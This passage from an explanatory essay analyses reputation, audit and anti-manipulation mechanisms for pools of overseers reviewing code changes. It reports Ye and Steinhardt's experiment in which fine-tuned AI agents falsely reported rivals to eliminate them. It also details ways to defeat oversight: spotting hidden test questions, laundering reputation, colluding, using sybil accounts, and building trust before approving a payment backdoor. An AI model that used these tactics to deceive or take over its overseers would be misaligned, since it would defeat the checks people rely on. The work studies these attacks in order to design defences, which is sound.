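If the pool only counted how many reports the audits confirmed, overseers would gain nothing by reading carefully. In the code example, someone who approves everything is right about 80% of changes, as often as a careful overseer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore use the same kind of subtraction as before. They take how often an overseer's reports match the audited answers on the same items and subtract how often they match audited answers on different items. A careful overseer scores 0.8 − 0.608, or 0.192 points per audited change, while someone who approves everything, or judges by length, scores zero.

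With flat pay for unaudited items, an overseer should read carefully if the expected gain from an audit is greater than the effort. If the effort is worth $c$ points and the scores of careful and careless overseers differ by $d$ points per audit, the pool has to audit at least this share of items:

$$\frac{c}{d}$$

If the effort of reading a change is equivalent to 0.02 points, the pool needs to audit about 10% of changes. Auditing at this rate works whatever the other overseers do, so overseers gain nothing by all taking the same shortcut.

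Adding peer prediction makes this much harder. If the pool uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's method on unaudited changes, two overseers who judge by length earn 0.5 points on each of them. The pool now has to audit about 70% of changes so that both overseers earn more from honest work than from the shortcut.

Larger rewards don't solve the problem either. Doubling all the points halves the burden of effort relative to the rewards, which lowers the required audit rate from 10% to 5% under flat rewards. With peer prediction, the rate only falls from 70% to 68%, because the reward for using the shortcut doubles too.

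Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown studied all the peer-prediction methods they knew of that need no advance knowledge of how reports are distributed. They prove that making honesty the most profitable equilibrium takes at least as many audits with any of these methods as with flat pay. They also report that a peer-marking system based on audits and flat pay worked well over three years in a large university class.

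The comparison assumes that overseers will find and use the most profitable shortcut. If they don't, peer prediction may add useful incentives between audits. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the rewards. Reputation points cost nothing to create, but if a pool pays money, more audits and smaller payments might be preferable.

Another way to reduce the number of audits needed is to arrange the overseers in layers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a scheme for students marking each other's work, in which teachers check the top layer and each layer below is scored against the one above. If the checks give the top layer enough reason to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium for everyone else. The scheme requires students to know which layer they are in.

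### How many audits does honesty need?

Many pool operators will want to keep some consensus scoring, because audits alone build up a record slowly. At an audit rate of 5%, an overseer must review 2,000 items to have 100 audited. But every item the pool scores by consensus adds to the reward for strategic agreement.

Return to the overseer who is 70% sure that a change is flawed and expects the pool to approve it with a probability of 0.75. It has already read the change, so effort no longer matters. Suppose the pool audits a random share $a$ of items and scores the others by consensus. The overseer's report then counts as correct with these probabilities:

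$$\text{reject: } 0.7a + 0.25(1-a) \qquad \text{approve: } 0.3a + 0.75(1-a)$$

Honesty raises the probability by 0.4 on an audited item and lowers it by 0.5 on an unaudited one. If the pool audits a fraction $a$ of items, rejecting is better only if $0.4a > 0.5(1-a)$, so the pool has to audit more than about 56% of items.

The pool can audit less if it gives audited items more weight in the reputation score. When it audits 5% of items, each audited item has to count about 24 times as much as an unaudited one. So if a mistake on an audited item removes a fifth of an overseer's reputation, disagreeing with the consensus on an unaudited item should remove no more than about 0.8%.

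These figures depend on how sure the overseer is and how strongly it expects the others to approve.

| Overseer's confidence in the flaw | Expected chance of approval | Audit rate needed | Weight needed at a 5% audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 56% | 24 times |
| 70% | 95% | 69% | 43 times |
| 99% | 75% | 34% | 10 times |
| 99% | 95% | 48% | 17 times |

When audited and unaudited items count equally toward reputation, even an overseer who is almost certain needs a high audit rate for the honest report to be the better choice. If only audited items count, any rate of random audits above zero is enough for all four overseers in the table.

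Auditing only the items on which overseers disagree can leave the incentive to conform in place, even though it may seem more efficient. Suppose the pool audits every change that our overseer rejects, but only 5% of those it approves. Rejecting now has a 0.7 probability of being scored as correct. Approving still has a slightly higher probability, 0.7275, because the pool usually scores approvals by consensus. The pool could fix this by giving about 4% more credit for a dissent that an audit confirms.

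However, disagreements are common in a large pool. If ten overseers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, at least one dissents on 89% of items, so auditing every dissent would take almost as much work as auditing everything.

### Hidden test questions

Crowdsourcing companies pay many people to do small online tasks. Instead of running fresh audits, they often mix in test questions with known answers, also called gold questions. An expert has to establish each answer only once, and the company can then use it to check many workers.

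Dasgupta and Ghosh reject both test questions and random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed to motivate workers, though they omit the formal argument. The later analysis of flat pay suggests they are too pessimistic, at least when a pool can offer large rewards for audited items.

A more serious weakness is that test questions work only if overseers can't recognise them. Dasgupta and Ghosh credit David Evans of the online education company Udacity with a similar concern about students who mark one another's work. Students may do their best on the assignments used to decide whether they are allowed to mark, then try less hard on the real ones.

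The incentive weakens even if an overseer can recognise only some of the tests. Suppose 10% of items are tests and an overseer recognises four out of five of them. Only about 2% of the remaining items are tests. The overseer can judge the recognised tests carefully and approve everything else, and nearly all its measured accuracy will come from the tests it judged carefully. The pool would then give a high weight to an overseer that hardly reads ordinary changes.

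Reusing test questions also makes them easier for workers to identify. Suppose a company has 50 test questions and gives each worker five of them at random, while each ordinary item goes to only three workers. If 30 workers compare the items they received, any item that at least four of them have seen must be a test. On average, this exposes about 35% of the tests, or about 86% if 60 workers compare items. The workers don't need to know the answers to do this, and they can share the list with everyone else.

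Adding new tests and retiring old ones limits the damage, but also removes much of the saving. A safer method is to choose items for audit at random after the overseers have reported. Overseers then can't tell from an item whether it will be checked, because nobody has decided yet. However, the pool needs a new audit each time.

### Auditors who make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that audits are always right. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown allow for random errors by auditors, as long as the errors aren't biased. Such errors reduce the reward for honesty but don't reverse it.

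Suppose an auditor is right 90% of the time on both sound and flawed changes. For the overseer who is 70% sure of a flaw, the chance that an audit will confirm it falls from 70% to 66%. If the other items are scored by consensus, the required audit rate rises from 56% to 61%. At a 5% audit rate, each audited item must count about 30 times as much as an unaudited one, up from 24.

Errors that the auditor shares with the majority are much more harmful. Suppose the auditor never raises a false alarm but catches only 40% of the kind of flaw the overseer suspects. The chance that an audit will confirm the flaw is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, so the overseer does better by approving the change even if the pool audits every item. Unless the auditor catches more than 71% of such flaws, no audit rate makes honesty the better strategy.

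More audits by the same auditor, or more weight on those audits, can't correct this. The pool needs an auditor who misses different flaws, or a more thorough check on fewer items. Designers can also plant flaws in sound changes, so that they know the right answer without relying on an auditor's judgement. But planted flaws have to be hard to tell from real ones, and designers can only plant the kinds of flaw they already know about.

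## Can an overseer build up trust and then spend it?

Audits reward overseers for being accurate on average, but an overseer can have an excellent average and still lie about the one item it cares about.

Suppose the same pool of ten overseers, with a learning rate of 0.2, has audited 100 routine code changes. Nine of the overseers got ten changes wrong each, so each has a reputation of about 0.107. The tenth took extra care and made no mistakes, so its reputation is still 1. It now holds 51% of the weight, enough to outvote the other nine together. If the next change hides a backdoor in the payment system, the tenth overseer can approve it alone.

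If an audit later finds the backdoor, the tenth overseer loses a fifth of its reputation, and its share of the weight falls from 51% to 45%. The penalty would be the same for missing a typo on a help page.

### Credibility as an investment

The idea comes from economics. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. A person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then benefit from exploiting that reputation.

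*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a five-round example. In each round, a board appoints either a safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it, or an able one, who is worth 1 if they follow the board's preferred policy and 0 if they follow the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the able candidate shares its aims, so if there were only one round, it would choose the safe candidate.

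Over five rounds, a disloyal candidate can do better by pretending to be loyal. They follow the board's policy for three rounds, betray the board in the fourth with probability one half, and always betray it in the fifth if they still have the job. The board knows this may happen but still appoints them for the first four rounds. The disloyal candidate earns 10 points in total, compared with 5 if the board had known their aims. The board also gains, averaging about 4.2 points instead of the 2.5 it would get from the safe candidate, because good work is useful to it whatever the candidate's motive.

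That result depends on every round being equally important. In an oversight pool, one bad decision can do more harm than hundreds of good reviews did good. If reputation ignores the stakes, the penalty for lying is the same on every item but the gain varies, so a dishonest overseer does best by waiting to lie on the most valuable item.

The pool can make the penalty depend on the stakes. If the payment change counted as ten routine changes, approving the backdoor would cut the tenth overseer's reputation to 0.107, level with the others. But the backdoor would already be in the system, and an honest overseer who missed it would lose just as much. A stricter design would cap the damage an overseer can do at the credit it has earned.

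Honest mistakes make betrayal harder to detect. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to insiders whose private information is sometimes wrong. When such an insider's announcement turns out to be false, the public can't be sure whether the insider lied. A dishonest insider can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out.

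### False reports by AI agents

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested reputation weights on AI agents that compete and can report one another for breaking the rules. An agent that the system removes earns nothing from then on, so a false report can eliminate a competitor.

The agents took part in three simulations, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

| Simulation | What the agents do | What they are rewarded for | Basis for the rules |
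|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Write posts advertising a product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising standards |
| Chatbots | Answer the same request as a rival | Winning a vote of five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | Take fish from a shared lake | Fish caught | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt created some of them by further training (fine-tuning) a language model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. These examples had nothing to do with the simulations, and the agents were instructed to follow the rules. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. The good agents came from the same model fine-tuned on good advice and secure code.

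At first, the system removed every agent that anyone reported. In the social media and chatbot simulations, the share of false reports was much higher among the fine-tuned bad agents than among the good ones, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors, although nobody had trained them to do this. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly after the same fine-tuning.

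In the fishing simulation, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt see this as evidence of strategy, because even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real offenders, whose overfishing harms everyone. But agents could also see one another's catches, which may simply have made the offenders easier to identify.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

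- **Naive** removes every reported agent.
- **Checked** asks a small language model, the verifier, to examine the reported agent's recent actions, and removes the agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** also removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
- **RepVote** gives each reporter a reputation. It adds up the reputations behind the reports against an agent, and calls the verifier only when the total reaches two-thirds. The verdict then changes the reporters' reputations.
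- **EscRepVote** does the same, but each further false report costs more than the one before.

The last two use a Beta reputation, named after a probability distribution that describes uncertainty about a rate, such as how often someone is right. If the verifier has confirmed $v$ of an agent's reports and rejected $f$, the agent's reputation is:

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha+v}{\alpha+\beta+v+\phi(f)}$$

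$\alpha$ works like a number of imaginary right answers and $\beta$ like a number of imaginary wrong ones, as in Berend and Kontorovich's correction for short records. Ye and Steinhardt set them to 2 and 1, so a newcomer starts at 2/3 and can trigger a check on its own. The function $\phi(f)$ is the penalty for false reports.

RepVote counts valid and false reports equally, so $\phi(f)=f$. After 20 valid and 10 false reports, an agent has a reputation of 22/33, or 2/3, the same as when it started. This allows reputation laundering, in which an agent offsets false reports with enough valid ones to stay trusted.

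Counting each false report three times makes laundering harder, but an agent can still do it indefinitely. EscRepVote instead counts the first false report as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on. Ten false reports add up to 165, and the same agent's reputation falls to 22/188.

| Penalty | $\phi(f)$ | Reputation after 20 valid and 10 false reports | Most false reports among 300 without falling below a newcomer |
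|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $f$ | 0.67 | 100 |
| Threefold | $3f$ | 0.42 | 42 |
| Escalating | $3f(f+1)/2$ | 0.12 | 9 |

With 3,000 reports, the first two limits grow about tenfold, to 1,000 and 428, while the escalating penalty allows only 30 false reports. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under the escalating penalty, any agent whose reports are false at a fixed rate, however small, eventually loses all its reputation.

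These formulas use only the totals, so an agent can file all its valid reports first and its false ones afterwards. Escalation limits how often it can lie after the first time, but the first lie still leaves it with most of its trust. After one false report, the score of an agent with 20 valid reports falls from 0.96 to 0.85, which is still far above a newcomer's.

In EscRepVote, this agent still has to get its lie past the verifier, because reputation only affects whether a check takes place. The ten code reviewers have no such safeguard, and their weights decide the outcome directly, so a single lie can be enough to change it.

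### Which mechanism worked best?

Ye and Steinhardt tested each mechanism in 12 settings, combining the three simulations with four kinds of bad agent: the fine-tuned agents, agents told to win at all costs, agents given an added hint about abusing reports, and agents explicitly told to abuse them. Another AI model judged which agents had really broken the rules.

The score measures how well a mechanism removes offenders while sparing innocent agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

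| Mechanism | Settings in which it was best | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 2 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 5 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

No mechanism was best in every setting. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its worst result was better than any other mechanism's worst. Backfire came first more often, mainly against agents that had a hint or an order to abuse reports. Such agents file many false reports, and Backfire removes an agent as soon as the verifier rejects one of its reports. But it also removes honest agents who make a mistake, and it scored lowest when the fine-tuned agents competed as chatbots.

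A designer who doesn't know what kind of dishonesty to expect therefore has some reason to prefer EscRepVote. How much it improves on RepVote is less certain. It scored higher in ten settings, but often by a small margin, and its scores vary a good deal between sets of runs. For example, with fine-tuned agents on social media, EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight runs and 3.40 in a separate test of four runs.

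The experiments also don't show how well these mechanisms work against a patient attacker. The agents could see who had been removed, but were not told directly whether the verifier had accepted their own reports. Their context, the text a model can draw on when it acts, included only the latest five rounds. These limits make it hard for an agent to plan to build up trust and exploit it at the best moment. The case for using escalation against such attacks rests on the formulas, which assume a single agent that lies at a steady rate.

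### What escalation does to honest reporters

Honest reporters also make mistakes, and these count toward the escalating penalty permanently. Ye and Steinhardt don't calculate the long-run effect, but it follows from their formula. The table shows the reputation of an honest reporter who is wrong 5% of the time.

| Reports | Mistakes | Equal penalty | Threefold penalty | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
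| 20 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 120 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 240 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 480 | 24 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

After 120 reports, the honest reporter has a lower reputation than a newcomer, although it is right 95% of the time. After 240, its reputation has fallen to 0.49. The simulations were too short to show much of this decline, because an agent that filed one report in each of the 15 rounds would make less than one mistake on average at this error rate.

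The verifier, which determines whether a report counts as valid, adds to the problem. It is a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, chosen because it takes little compute to run. If it wrongly rejects accurate reports, an honest reporter is penalized, at an escalating rate, for the verifier's mistakes as well as its own.

One possible fix is to count only the latest 100 reports. The honest reporter would then have about five mistakes on its record at any time and a reputation of 0.68, just above a newcomer's. But an attacker could also file five false reports in every 100 without falling below a newcomer. Unlike the honest reporter, whose mistakes would be scattered, the attacker could save all five for the cases it cares about. Any rule that forgives honest mistakes also leaves room for some lies, which is the difficulty Benabou and Laroque described.

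The pool can look for this pattern by checking whether an overseer's errors are concentrated on important items. If five errors fell at random among 100 items, the chance that all five would be among the ten most important is about three in a million. But important items may also be harder to judge, in which case honest overseers would make more errors on them too. The check also can't detect an attacker who lies only once, because a single error doesn't form a pattern.

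### Starting again under a new name

Under the escalating penalty, an agent with 20 valid and 10 false reports has a reputation of 0.12. If it can open a new account, its reputation immediately returns to 0.67. Even the honest reporter with 12 mistakes would gain by opening one.

The multiplicative rule makes a new identity even more valuable. In the earlier example, nine of the ten overseers had reputations of 0.107 after 100 audited changes. A newcomer with the usual starting reputation of 1 would immediately have more than nine times the weight of each of them.

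*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when people can freely change their names. It describes a woman who told false stories to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found her out, she moved to other groups and did the same.

In their model, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. When names are permanent, nearly everyone can cooperate, because players punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. When players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment.

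One solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans cooperate with one another but often cheat newcomers, who have to accept it. For example, if 10% of a large population leaves each round and new players replace them, veterans need to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. At that rate, a player who betrays someone and starts again as a newcomer loses at least as much as they gained from the betrayal.

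The burden falls on honest newcomers because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. Players could try to be fairer by distrusting newcomers only after someone has just cheated. In a large population, however, somebody cheats or makes a mistake in almost every round, so newcomers would nearly always face distrust anyway. Friedman and Resnick prove that, once occasional mistakes are possible, no stable arrangement does significantly better than making newcomers pay. If a share $\delta$ of the players leaves each round, the best achievable average payoff is close to:

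$$1-\frac{\delta}{2-\delta}$$

With 10% of players leaving each round, the loss is about 5% of what full cooperation would produce. With 20%, it is about 11%.

An oversight pool can impose a similar burden on newcomers by giving them little weight. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=9$ in the Beta formula, a newcomer starts at 0.10. An overseer with 20 valid and 10 false reports would have 0.11 under the escalating penalty, so it would gain nothing by changing its name. But an honest newcomer would need 17 confirmed reports in a row to reach the 0.67 that Ye and Steinhardt give newcomers at once. If the pool audits 5% of items, that takes about 340 reviews.

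Entry fees are another option, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor honest people. They prefer an intermediary that issues each person only one permanent name per community. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the name without learning which person uses it. Others can then immediately trust a newcomer who has a permanent name, because a bad record would follow that person, and can distrust anyone who uses a replaceable name.

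Without permanent names, the dues required of newcomers have to match what a cheat can gain. In Friedman and Resnick's model, every meeting has the same stakes, so modest dues are enough. But if an overseer can gain as much from one code change as from hundreds of ordinary ones, the pool would have to make every honest newcomer work for a very long time before trusting them with such a change.

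## How can colluders or fake accounts take over a pool, and can it be prevented?

The overseer who waited to approve a backdoor worked alone and had to build an excellent record first. A group can take over a pool sooner, and no single member needs a majority of the weight.

Suppose three of the ten overseers secretly share their answers. Each checks a third of the code changes thoroughly and copies the others' verdicts on the rest, so all three get the first 50 audited changes right. The other seven work alone and get 10% wrong, or five changes each. With a learning rate of 0.2, the three still have a reputation of 1 each, while the seven have 0.33 each, or 2.29 together, so the three hold 57% of the weight.

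They then start approving flawed changes that the other seven reject. The table shows their share of the weight before each vote.

| Flawed change | Share of the three, if an audit exposes each flaw at once | Share of the three, with consensus scoring |
|---|---|---|
| First | 57% | 57% |
| Second | 51% | 62% |
| Third | 46% | 67% |

With immediate audits, the group pushes through two wrong decisions before it loses control. With consensus scoring, its control grows because the seven lose reputation each time they object. If the pool audits a random 5% of changes and ignores the rest, the group can push through about 40 wrong decisions before audits catch two.

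The group also gains by waiting. Every ten further audited changes add one mistake to the record of each of the seven, which lets the group carry one more wrong decision. After 100 audited changes, it could carry seven.

The collusion is hard to detect in advance because overseers who are always right always agree with one another, so the group's answers look like those of three excellent reviewers. Only shared mistakes reveal it. If three independent reviewers each err on 1% of changes, all three will err on the same change about one time in a million. The pool could therefore count the three as a single vote after their first joint mistake, and they would lose the second decision. But this rule would also penalize three honest reviewers who all missed an unusually well-hidden flaw.

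One person can also play all three parts by opening several accounts. These fake identities, called sybils in computer science, may not need a good record. If newcomers start with a reputation of 1, three new accounts can outvote the seven veterans on their first day. Starting newcomers at 0.1 raises the number of accounts needed to 23, which is little protection if accounts are free.

### A simulated attack on Community Notes

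Community Notes shows a note only if raters from both political camps find it helpful, which should make a takeover by a minority harder. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* tested this by running X's published code on simulated raters and notes. The raters gave about 1.84 million ratings, spread as unevenly as real ratings on X. The researchers assigned each note a true helpfulness and political position, so they knew which notes deserved to appear.

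They then made some of the raters "bad". A bad rater rates a note honestly if it isn't helpful enough to appear. If the note is helpful enough, the bad rater swaps the chances of marking it Helpful and Not Helpful, so it usually gets marked Not Helpful.

| What the bad raters do | Share of bad raters at which the system fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mark down every helpful note | About 12% | No helpful note appears, and every note that does appear is unhelpful |
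| Mark down helpful notes about 70% of the time | More than 20% | The same |
| Mark down only helpful notes from one political side | About 20% | No helpful note from that side appears, while the other side's notes are unaffected |

The first two attacks require no coordination. The third lets a political group keep corrections off its own side's posts, and the effect becomes visible when only about 5% of raters take part. Polarisation makes the attack easier. Hiding nine-tenths of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how divided the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

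The helpfulness filter is meant to remove bad raters by excluding those who too rarely match the notes' final status. It works while bad raters are few, because honest raters then decide the status and the bad ones rarely match it. When bad raters reach about 12%, they push so many helpful notes below the threshold that the final status begins to match their ratings, and the filter keeps them. Against the one-sided attack, most of the raters it removed were honest, even when it also removed many bad ones. As in the tests with honest raters, switching the filter off made little difference.

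A one-sided attack reduced the share of targeted notes that appeared from about 20% to 1%. A platform could detect such an attack by watching for a drop like this, but it would have to know which side each note is on, and the algorithm's estimates of this can be poor.

Real raters may behave differently from simulated ones. The bad raters in the simulation could also judge a note's true helpfulness, which real attackers often can't. Even with only honest raters, the algorithm hid 30–40% of helpful notes in the most favourable realistic setting and over 40% in most others. Sparse ratings probably explain much of this. In a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones, although some other settings also differed.

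The data behind the simulation cover about 1.15 million raters on X, so attacking the whole system with 12% of them would take roughly 138,000 people. Removing one particular note should take far fewer, because the average note in the data has only 71 ratings.

### Organised down-rating

People do try to get individual notes removed. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes a campaign by Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. The channel's X account had posted an unsupported claim that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. A note disputing the claim became Helpful about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. About 24 hours later, the note lost its Helpful status and no longer appeared on the post.

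The Tow Center found at least twenty other such requests from Shadow of Ezra and a second channel, The General. It doesn't report how many subscribers were contributors to Community Notes, or how many of the other notes disappeared. Notes also lose their status through ordinary disagreement, so the campaign may not have caused the change.

Subscribers who answered the call could mark the note down without risking their helpfulness scores, because ratings submitted after a note has a status don't count toward those scores.

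The quality-sensitivity method of Goyal and colleagues offers some protection. When they added simulated groups of attackers to real ratings from X, the attacks moved the targeted notes' helpfulness estimates much less under this method than under the standard algorithm. Raters who voted at random or always the same way ended up with little influence, as did pure partisans.

Goyal and colleagues describe this as a defence against naive attacks and don't claim a full guarantee. The method calculates a rater's sensitivity from their whole history, so someone who rates honestly for months and occasionally answers a call on Telegram would keep most of their influence. New accounts start with a sensitivity of 1, which gives them the same influence everyone has in the standard model. The model also places them near the political centre until they have rated enough notes. Agreement across camps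 counts most, so a new account that looks neutral is valuable to an attacker.

### The Influence Limiter

The filter on Community Notes fails because bad raters can change the standard it compares them with. Several defences with mathematical guarantees instead use a standard that attackers can't change, which is whether the advice turned out to be right for the person who relied on it.

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), designed one for systems that use other people's ratings to predict whether someone will like a film or an article. Their Influence Limiter can be adapted to the pool of code reviewers, with an audit in place of the user's own later rating:

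1. The pool starts with a forecast, such as an 80% chance that a change is sound. The overseers report one after another, and each report moves the forecast.
2. The pool records how far each report moved it.
3. When an audit reveals the right answer, the pool calculates how much each movement reduced or increased the forecast's error. It adds a reduction to the overseer's credit and subtracts an increase.
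4. On the next item, the pool limits each overseer's influence so that its report can't add more error than its credit plus a small allowance.

Suppose the pool uses squared error and the allowance is 0.01. A newcomer has no credit, so it can move the 80% forecast only slightly.

| Newcomer's report | New forecast | Credit earned if the report is right |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 80.6% | 0.002 |
| Reject | 77.6% | 0.037 |

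A correct warning earns about 15 times as much as a correct approval, because the pool already expected the change to be sound. After one correct warning, the newcomer can risk an error of 0.047 on the next item, nearly five times as much as before.

The designer chooses $n$, the largest number of fake accounts the pool should withstand, and $c$, the total damage the designer will accept, then gives each account an allowance of $c/n$. Resnick and Sami prove, under mild technical assumptions, that an attacker with up to $n$ accounts can't add more than $c$ to the total error over all items. With $n=1{,}000$ and $c=10$, the allowance is 0.01, and the worst total damage is equivalent to turning ten perfect forecasts completely wrong. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many of the other raters are honest.

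An attacker might try to create credit by having one account make an absurd report and another correct it. The second account gains what the first one loses, and the first can't lose more than its credit plus its allowance. The attacker therefore gains only the allowances, which add up to at most $c$.

Overseers also still gain the most influence by reporting honestly, because they earn the most credit by making the forecast as accurate as they can.

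The guarantee limits only net damage, so an overseer that has done a lot of good can later do as much harm. The three colluders could do enough harm to cancel the credit they earned on their first 50 changes, leaving the pool with no overall gain and almost no loss. This is reassuring only if errors on all items matter about equally, or if the pool weights errors by their stakes.

The pool also measures damage only on audited changes. If it audits a random 5% of changes, a limit of 10 on audited damage allows about 200 across all changes.

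Resnick and Sami also note that they count only a rating's immediate effect on the forecast, although a false rating can distort later forecasts too. Recommender systems often use well-known formulas, so an attacker can work out these later effects in advance. They leave this problem for future research.

### What protection costs honest overseers

The Influence Limiter also restricts honest newcomers, whose first reports hardly count. Resnick and Sami measure this cost as the information the system discards, which is the extra error caused by limiting an honest rater. Summed over all the items the rater judges, it is at most of the order of:

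$$\log\frac{n}{c}$$

The logarithm appears because a rater who keeps making useful reports can multiply its influence with each one. If the designer keeps $c$ at 10 but prepares for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, the pool loses about 2.5 times as much information from each honest rater. A pool with a few regular reviewers can absorb this loss, but one with thousands of occasional reviewers may discard most of what they know, because few of them stay long enough to gain influence.

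Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of $\log(n/c)$ from every honest rater. Their proof uses an attacker whose accounts guess at random.

Suppose each fake account tosses a coin to decide whether to approve each change. An account has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row, so an attacker with 1,000 accounts can expect about one of them to do it. With a million accounts, the attacker can expect about one to be right twenty times in a row. The system can't distinguish the lucky account from a real expert, so it has to limit the decision power of both until they have judged more items. Each doubling of the number of fake accounts adds about one item to the number they must judge.

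If the attacker can open unlimited accounts, the wait never ends. A system could withstand this only by discarding everything honest raters report, which would make it useless.

### Trust only for votes that help

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) makes different assumptions and can tolerate an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, as long as no more than $M$ of them vote on any one item. The system helps a user find good items among many, such as interesting stories on the news-sharing site Digg. In software, it might suit a case where an AI agent writes 20 versions of a change and the pool needs to find one that works.

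Accounts can only vote for items, and each account starts with no trust. If the voters for an item have enough trust between them to reach a fixed threshold, the system recommends it. If no item reaches the threshold, the system picks one at random. The user tries the item and reports whether it was good, and the system updates the voters' trust:

- If an item below the threshold was good, any voters without trust share a small fixed amount, and then the trust of every voter for the item doubles.
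- If the item was bad, its voters lose half their trust.
- If an item at or above the threshold was good, nobody's trust changes.

The last rule stops accounts from earning trust by voting for items that trusted voters have already identified. Yu and colleagues use the same reasoning to reject trial periods. If a newcomer's votes count only after ten correct ones, a fake account can vote for ten obviously good items and then cheat, and its first ten votes help no one because the system ignores votes during the trial.

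But honest accounts can miss out in the same way. Fake accounts can even vote for good items to push them over the threshold, so that honest voters for those items gain nothing.

DSybil also depends on a small group of honest "guides" who have the same taste as the user and between them vote for a large share of the good items. It doesn't need to know who they are. The argument for its guarantee has three parts:

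1. A guide's trust doubles whenever the user finds a good item below the threshold that the guide voted for. After a limited number of doublings, the guide's vote is enough to recommend an item by itself.
2. This limits how many good items the user can find below the threshold, and fake accounts can gain trust only from those items.
3. With the usual settings, the trust they gain from one such item pays for at most three bad recommendations.

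If $D$ guides cover a share $f$ of the good items, at least a share $p$ of the items on offer are good, and at most $W$ honest users vote on any item, the expected number of bad recommendations is at most:

$$\frac{1+2p}{pf}\,D\left\lceil \log_2 4(W+M)\right\rceil$$

The brackets around the logarithm mean rounding up. Suppose ten guides cover 60% of the good items, half of all items are good, and up to 1,000 honest users vote on each item. With a million fake votes per item, the user gets at most about 1,470 bad recommendations, however long the attack lasts. With ten billion, the limit is 2,400. Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this logarithmic growth.

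A test of DSybil used a year of voting data from Digg, where a good story had about 1,239 honest voters on average. With up to ten billion fake votes on each item, about 12% of recommendations were bad. The share fell to 6% for a user who had used the system for a day before the attack, and to 4% for one who had used it for a month, because the guides had already gained trust.

A pool that reviews code usually has to decide on every change, while DSybil can ignore items it has no information about. If the only available change has no trusted voters, DSybil recommends it anyway. A pool that prioritizes safety would reject or audit the change instead.

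### When overseers rarely meet the same user

The Influence Limiter and DSybil learn whom to trust from the experience of one user, or of a group receiving the same recommendations, and they need repeated advice from the same accounts. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) removes this requirement by pooling the experience of many users, even though most of them may be malicious.

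In each round, a user can accept or refuse a resource, such as a product or a service. Accepting brings a payoff between −1 and 1. The goal is for honest users to do nearly as well as if they had shared their experiences and quickly learned which resources to accept. Christiano proves that his system comes close to this after a number of rounds per user that doesn't depend on the size of the community. The quality of the resources can change over time, and nobody has to use the same one twice.

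An earlier version of the paper, Christiano (2014), explains one way to do this. A central planner keeps a table of the probability that it will let each pair of participants interact. Every probability starts at 1. After each interaction, a learning algorithm uses the reported gain or loss to decide which probabilities to raise and which to lower. It changes them gradually, so trust can form between people who have never met but are linked by a chain of others.

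The planner's guarantee limits how far an honest group's results can fall below what its members would have gained by interacting only with one another. It holds for every possible group of honest participants at once, so they don't have to identify one another in advance. If each participant has had $k$ interactions on average, each dishonest participant adds at most on the order of $k^{2/3}$ to the honest group's shortfall. Christiano also proves that no system can reduce this amount below the order of $k^{1/2}$. For an average of 1,000 interactions, ignoring constant factors, these figures are 100 and about 32.

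The total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of dishonest accounts, while DSybil's limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of fake votes. Christiano acknowledges that his method gives weaker protection per fake account, and presents this as a tradeoff for not needing repeated advice from the same source.

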